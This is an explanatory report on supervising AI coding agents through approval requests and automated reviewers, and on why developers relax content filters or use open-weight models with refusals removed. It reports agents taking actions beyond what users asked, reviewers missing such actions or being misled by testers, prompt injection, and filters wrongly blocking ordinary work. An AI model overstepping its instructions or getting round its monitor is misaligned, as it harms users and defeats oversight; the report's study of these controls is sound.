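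### What independent studies found

People with no software background did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

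These participants had nothing at risk either, so low stakes can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. Yan described each action in plain language, and the participants' main task was to approve or refuse actions, whereas the testers had code to work on. Unwanted actions were also common, and someone with reason to refuse seven requests out of 18 is more likely to keep reading than someone with reason to refuse one in several dozen.

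Reducing the number of requests didn't help by itself. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and asked the participants about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, about the same as the first group. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, mostly because participants approved unwanted actions when asked.

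Developers' own accounts suggest that they read selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about approval requests:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
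| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Respondents probably overstate how carefully they read the requests, so fewer than half may read them carefully. But most say they save their attention for the requests that could lead to the most harm, as they should according to the calculation above.

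Another survey casts some doubt on this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged only from 21%, for reading passwords and other secrets, to 36%, for using the internet or connected services. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone were less careful than the rest about six of the seven kinds.

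Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with approvals. Of those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because an action can do damage that never appears in the finished code.

Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues found that how much people used agents didn't explain the gap. Perhaps developers who approve carelessly run into more problems and so know more about them. The result gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks would make them read approval requests.

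### Letting software decide

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. An AI model now reviews what Claude Code is about to do and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic made this check the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, and in October announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. By 12 November it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

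Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI offers an automated reviewer for Codex, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has made one the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

Anthropic says that among its business customers, developers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. But these developers or their employers chose to use it. A developer who already gives an agent long tasks has more reason to adopt the check, and would probably complete more changes even without it.

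The check's advantage over a person also depends on how careful the person is. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive users do catch dangerous actions. Anthropic conceded that the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

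Agents may also do more once they no longer have to wait for approval. In the experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the check missed 11%, so an agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions with the check for as many to get through. But the check would let more through than a user who catches 90%, even if the agent did no more than before.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests don't make people safe, but wants more independent tests of the alternative. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the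 test mostly measured the models' own resistance to such attacks. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving actions, and warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

### Which requests are worth keeping

Even the companies that replaced most approval requests want people to decide on some actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and OpenAI wants higher-risk actions held for review. Users seem to agree, since 65% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

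People can review requests carefully when there are few of them. In OpenAI's snapshot, only three of the 720 actions ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. Spending a minute on each of the three would take three minutes, whereas spending a minute on all 720 would take 12 hours. The user may also have information that the check lacks, such as whether she agreed to the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

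However, if an agent asks only about actions that the check has refused, users can't stop the ones it wrongly allows. A team could also require approval for a short list of actions, such as deleting live data or sending money, even when the check allows them. The list has to stay short, because if nearly everything a team works on counts as critical, its developers will be back to approving dozens of requests a day.

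An approval request also has to show what the action will do. Users can judge "This will permanently delete 4,000 customer records" much more easily than the command that does it. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some showed a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. They stepped in when something looked wrong. This only helps if they notice the problem in time, so an action that can't be undone still needs a decision beforehand.

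## Why do developers switch off or remove the safety features of AI models?

Developers' reasons for weakening safety features range from unblocking harmless text to planning fraud, and nobody has measured how common each reason is. Relaxing a filter can be sensible for everyone when only the developer's own staff see the results. But when a developer publishes a model that no longer refuses anything, the harm falls mainly on people who had no say in the decision.

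A developer who builds an application on another company's AI model can weaken its safety measures by relaxing a filter through a setting the provider offers, or by leaving out a separate safety filter that the model's maker recommends. If the model is open-weight, she can also alter it so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or download a copy that somebody else has altered. A model altered this way is called a safety-modified model. Relaxing or omitting a filter leaves the model's own training in place, so it still refuses many requests, but altering the model removes that protection too.

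### Filter settings that providers offer

Google and Microsoft both let business customers adjust the filters around their models, but they start from opposite defaults. The table follows Google's *Safety settings* and Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft rents out:

| | Google (Gemini 2.5 and later) | Microsoft (OpenAI models) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Adjustable filters are off | Blocks content of medium and high severity |
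| Who can relax the filters | Already off | Any customer, up to blocking only high severity |
| Who can switch them off | Already off | Only customers whom Microsoft has approved |

Google leaves the extra filters off by default because it considers the models safe enough without them. Its earlier default blocked anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. A developer who never opens the settings therefore gets less filtering than before, though not necessarily less protection, if the newer models are better at refusing. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filters against child sexual abuse material and certain personal information always stay on.

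Microsoft's customers can also lose the filter without choosing to. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still goes through if the filter is down or too slow, and the developer can tell only by checking the reply for an error message.

Neither company's documentation gives the number of customers who change these settings. The security company Wiz surveyed 100 cloud and security specialists, and Virtualization Review's *AI Booms, but Cloud Security Lags* (2025) reports that 87% of their organisations used AI services and 13% had security controls made specifically for AI. These figures are a poor substitute because such controls may not be content filters, and an organisation without any may still have its provider's default filter.

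### Leaving out a separate filter

Developers who run open-weight models on their own machines don't get the provider's filters, so they have to find and install their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, reports that developers often struggle to find a filter with the behaviour, speed and performance they need. For example, two versions of Google's ShieldGemma filter handle only English text, so they would be little use in a French chatbot. Every check also delays the model's answer.

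Developers may also not know which safeguards to install. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed 86. Most were well aware that AI can leak data, behave unpredictably or help people who misuse it. But their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were choosing a model, and their main complaint was the lack of concrete guidance. The study didn't measure how many left out a filter, but it suggests that some omissions come from not knowing what to do rather than from deciding that safety isn't worth the effort.

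### How many altered models exist

Most safety-modified models are on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Estimates of their number vary with the search method:

| Source | Number found | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | 11,598 | Altered models, out of more than 700,000 models |
| Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Listings, when the site had over 2 million models |
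| 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) | 12,360 | Listings, including copies and 178 sets of training data |
| Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* | Over 6,000 | Listings of one type of altered model |

The last figure, 6,000 listings, comes from a 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, which gives about 600 for 2024. If many of the added listings are copies, the number of different models grew less than tenfold. 10a Labs, a security company, found that only 3,471 of the 12,360 listings it examined were original alterations, and that other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average. At the same ratio, NPR's 6,000 listings would contain about 1,800 different models.

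According to 10a Labs, removing refusals became much easier in late 2025, and the number of newly altered models published each month rose from about 89 before then to about 338 afterwards.

Altered models answer most requests that unaltered ones refuse. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% on average, and to five unaltered models, which complied with 19.2%. One poorly protected unaltered model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. Small altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, so removing the refusals had not broken them.

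However, the 80% does not measure danger, because Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and some of the requests were unsafe only by the standards of Chinese law. One was for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which many people outside China would want a model to write.

### What downloads can't show

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads of altered models in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads of altered models, and twenty supplied 85.8%.

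Even the total number of downloads is uncertain. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total, which is four times Sokhansanj's figure. The two studies chose which models to include in different ways. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the 8,608 listings may include fiction-writing models that nobody altered to stop them from refusing requests.

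Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. A company that starts a new cloud machine every night and downloads the same model to it adds 365 downloads a year, while another may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Copies downloaded from other sites aren't counted. Most importantly, the count doesn't show what people ask the model. The original developer can't see the requests because the model runs on users' own computers, which can be offline.

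### Filters that block ordinary work

The clearest complaints come from developers whose filters blocked harmless text. *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering* (9 Spl, 2023) comes from a developer who was using Microsoft's service to analyse survey answers when the filter blocked some that seemed quite ordinary. He wanted to opt out because his own team wrote the prompts. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025) reports that the filter flagged an instruction telling a French chatbot to ask users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you".

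Professionals in sensitive fields run into the same problem more often. In a forum answer, Din (2026) wrote that Microsoft's protections can block business and medical requests, and advised a developer to switch off the protections against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Switching them off may stop the false alarms, but it also removes a defence against real attacks.

Security specialists have reason to use an altered model, since they need to write the kind of attack they are trying to stop. The head of an AI security company told NPR that such models help with security research and catching criminals. A terrorism researcher added that police could use them to simulate attacks.

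These forum posts and interviews establish that the problems exist, but not how often filters go wrong, because people whose filters work well have no reason to post.

### Fiction, sex and imposed values

Some people want content that the provider has decided not to offer. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied comments on a forum for people who run open models. Of 42 comments about roleplay, in which the user and the model act out a story, 24 were favourable. One woman preferred erotic roleplay to pornography, which she found too centred on men. NPR found several people on the social network X who said they had made pornography with altered models.

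Google accepts a milder version of this motive. Its documentation gives writing video game dialogue as an example of a good reason to allow more "dangerous" content.

Other people object to a company deciding what they may ask. In the same forum study, users argued in 26 of 34 comments on censorship that models shouldn't be censored. The developer of a program that removes refusals complained to NPR of a "stifling intellectual climate" created by the few companies that set the rules. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his complaint is easy to understand when the restrictions are political. *R1dacted* (2025) describes politically sensitive questions that Chinese models refused and other models answered factually. Someone who alters a Chinese model to get those answers is removing a restriction that many people would not call a safety feature.

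Curiosity is also a motive, at least among people who jailbreak unaltered chatbots. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed about 900 users, of whom 28% had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information were each given as motives by 13% or 14% of the whole sample. Better filters would satisfy only some of those who wanted specific information.

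### Crime and convenience

The evidence of criminal use is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted an AI model to make scam calls and was recommended a program that removes refusals. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack.

10a Labs tried to measure intent by looking at 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models:

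| Purpose of the application | Share |
|---|---|
| General chatbots | 37% |
| Computer security | 16% |
| Processing documents | 16% |
| Sexual roleplay and stories | 6% |
| Dedicated malware generators | 0.5% |
| Other, such as coding tools | 25% |

Across all these purposes, the study classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. The malicious group includes content that exploits the absence of safeguards as well as hacking and fraud, so 25% is not an estimate of how many developers are criminals. An AI model sorted the applications, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The study also covers only public code, and careful criminals would avoid publishing theirs.

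Many of these developers may have had no strong view about refusals and apparently took what was easy to install. One family of altered models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular download service lets developers install it with a single command. The number of applications also began to rise at about the time this service matured, months before the surge in newly altered models. Ease of installation would also explain why so many document-processing programs use a model that never refuses, though they have little obvious need for one.

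### Who gains and who bears the harm

A developer who removes a model's safeguard may risk almost nothing of her own, depending on who uses the modified model, whereas someone who skips a password rule mostly risks his own account.

If a filter wrongly blocks 100 survey answers a month and an analyst spends two minutes dealing with each by hand, switching the filter off saves him over three hours a month. Hardly anyone else is worse off, because only his colleagues see the results. A company that runs a companion chatbot for teenagers would save the same time by switching off the same filter, but it would put its users at risk of getting a harmful answer. A sensible provider would therefore let the analyst switch the filter off but refuse the company.

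If anyone can download an altered model, both honest and dishonest people can use it. In the earlier example, a user lost 92 minutes a year, worth $22 at Herley's wage, because the model wrongly refused one request in 200. If 10,000 honest people avoid that loss by using an altered model, together they gain $222,000 a year. The average loss reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025 was $20,699, so eleven extra frauds of that size a year would cost the victims more than all the honest users gained. Each honest user would still be $22 better off and would have no reason to stop using the altered model.

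Thousands of AI models with their safety features removed are already available, and a criminal who can't get one can use another. A person who publishes one more can therefore say, with some justification, that it makes no difference. This is less true of the first altered copy of a new, more capable model, which may allow attacks that older models couldn't help with.

Altered models can also harm their users. A researcher who studies terrorism told NPR that some of these models cheerfully encourage plans for violence, and worried about their effect on someone with no other social contact.

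### What holds businesses back

Most businesses probably keep the default settings, judging by how strongly defaults influence people elsewhere, as in the trial of passkeys on the medical booking website. This is reassuring for Microsoft's filters, which are on by default, but not for Google's adjustable filters, which are off by default.

Companies also have more to lose than hobbyists. Microsoft holds its customers responsible for following its code of conduct. It also requires some customers to keep certain filters on to stay covered by its copyright commitment, a promise to defend them against copyright claims. A developer who switches off one of these filters takes on a legal risk herself, which gives her a reason to consider harm that she would otherwise ignore.

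Commercial hosts mostly avoid altered models. Sokhansanj found only one altered model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service through which developers rent models from many companies. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would explain this, though weak demand might too. But 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it, mainly by advertising that it doesn't refuse requests.

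### Making safeguards less of a nuisance

Honest developers have less reason to switch off a filter that makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused fewer requests than the older design and resisted attacks better, so it seems possible to reduce mistakes without weakening protection.

Developers with unusual needs also require an approved way to relax a filter. Microsoft has one, but only its "managed customers" can apply to switch the filters off completely, and it is not currently accepting new managed customers. If the filter still blocks an ordinary developer's medical text at its loosest setting, the developer might turn to an open-weight model with no filter. An approval process that is too hard to enter can therefore leave the public less safe than a more open one.

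Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individuals adjust a model to their own values, so that they don't have to choose between a company's rules and no rules. This could satisfy novelists and people who object to political restrictions, though it would not satisfy fraudsters. Someone would also still have to decide which limits no community may change.

### Duties on people who alter or host models

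Making people who alter models liable for the resulting harm would in principle correct their incentives, but it would be hard to enforce because many are anonymous hobbyists. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had altered models, and 61% of them had published only one altered model. Even if a court could identify the people responsible, they could rarely pay for serious harm.

Hosting sites are easier to find, and three accounts supplied 52% of the repackaged models that 10a Labs found. But removing the originals does little once others have copied them. One account had published 192 altered models, from which other people had made about 1,800 copies, so deleting the originals would leave 90% of the listings in place. The developer who spoke to NPR was already working to keep his program available in case hosting sites take altered models down.

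Removing altered models from hosting sites could still reduce casual use. If developers choose an altered model because they can install it with one command, some will choose an ordinary model when that is easier. Determined criminals would find a copy anyway. Hosts currently do much less than remove these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of altered models as not suitable for all audiences, and a label doesn't stop anyone from downloading them.

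Banning every model that doesn't refuse would also affect security researchers and others with lawful uses. The *International AI Safety Report*, as NPR describes it, suggests that hosts limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That rule is narrower, but it would not cover general-purpose models that criminals use for fraud.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

Before releasing a model, the original developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model doesn't know it even if someone later removes its refusals. NPR mentions early research in which filtering out content related to biological weapons reduced how often models gave harmful information.

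This suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It can't prevent scams, because a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. It may also make the model less useful to biologists, who would then have a reason to choose another. Users can also supply some of the missing knowledge by giving the model documents.

Before releasing a model's weights, developers can also test how much harm it could do without its refusals, since other people will probably remove them. If it could do too much, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through a service with filters. The developer has to decide this before release, because nobody can recall copies of the weights afterwards.
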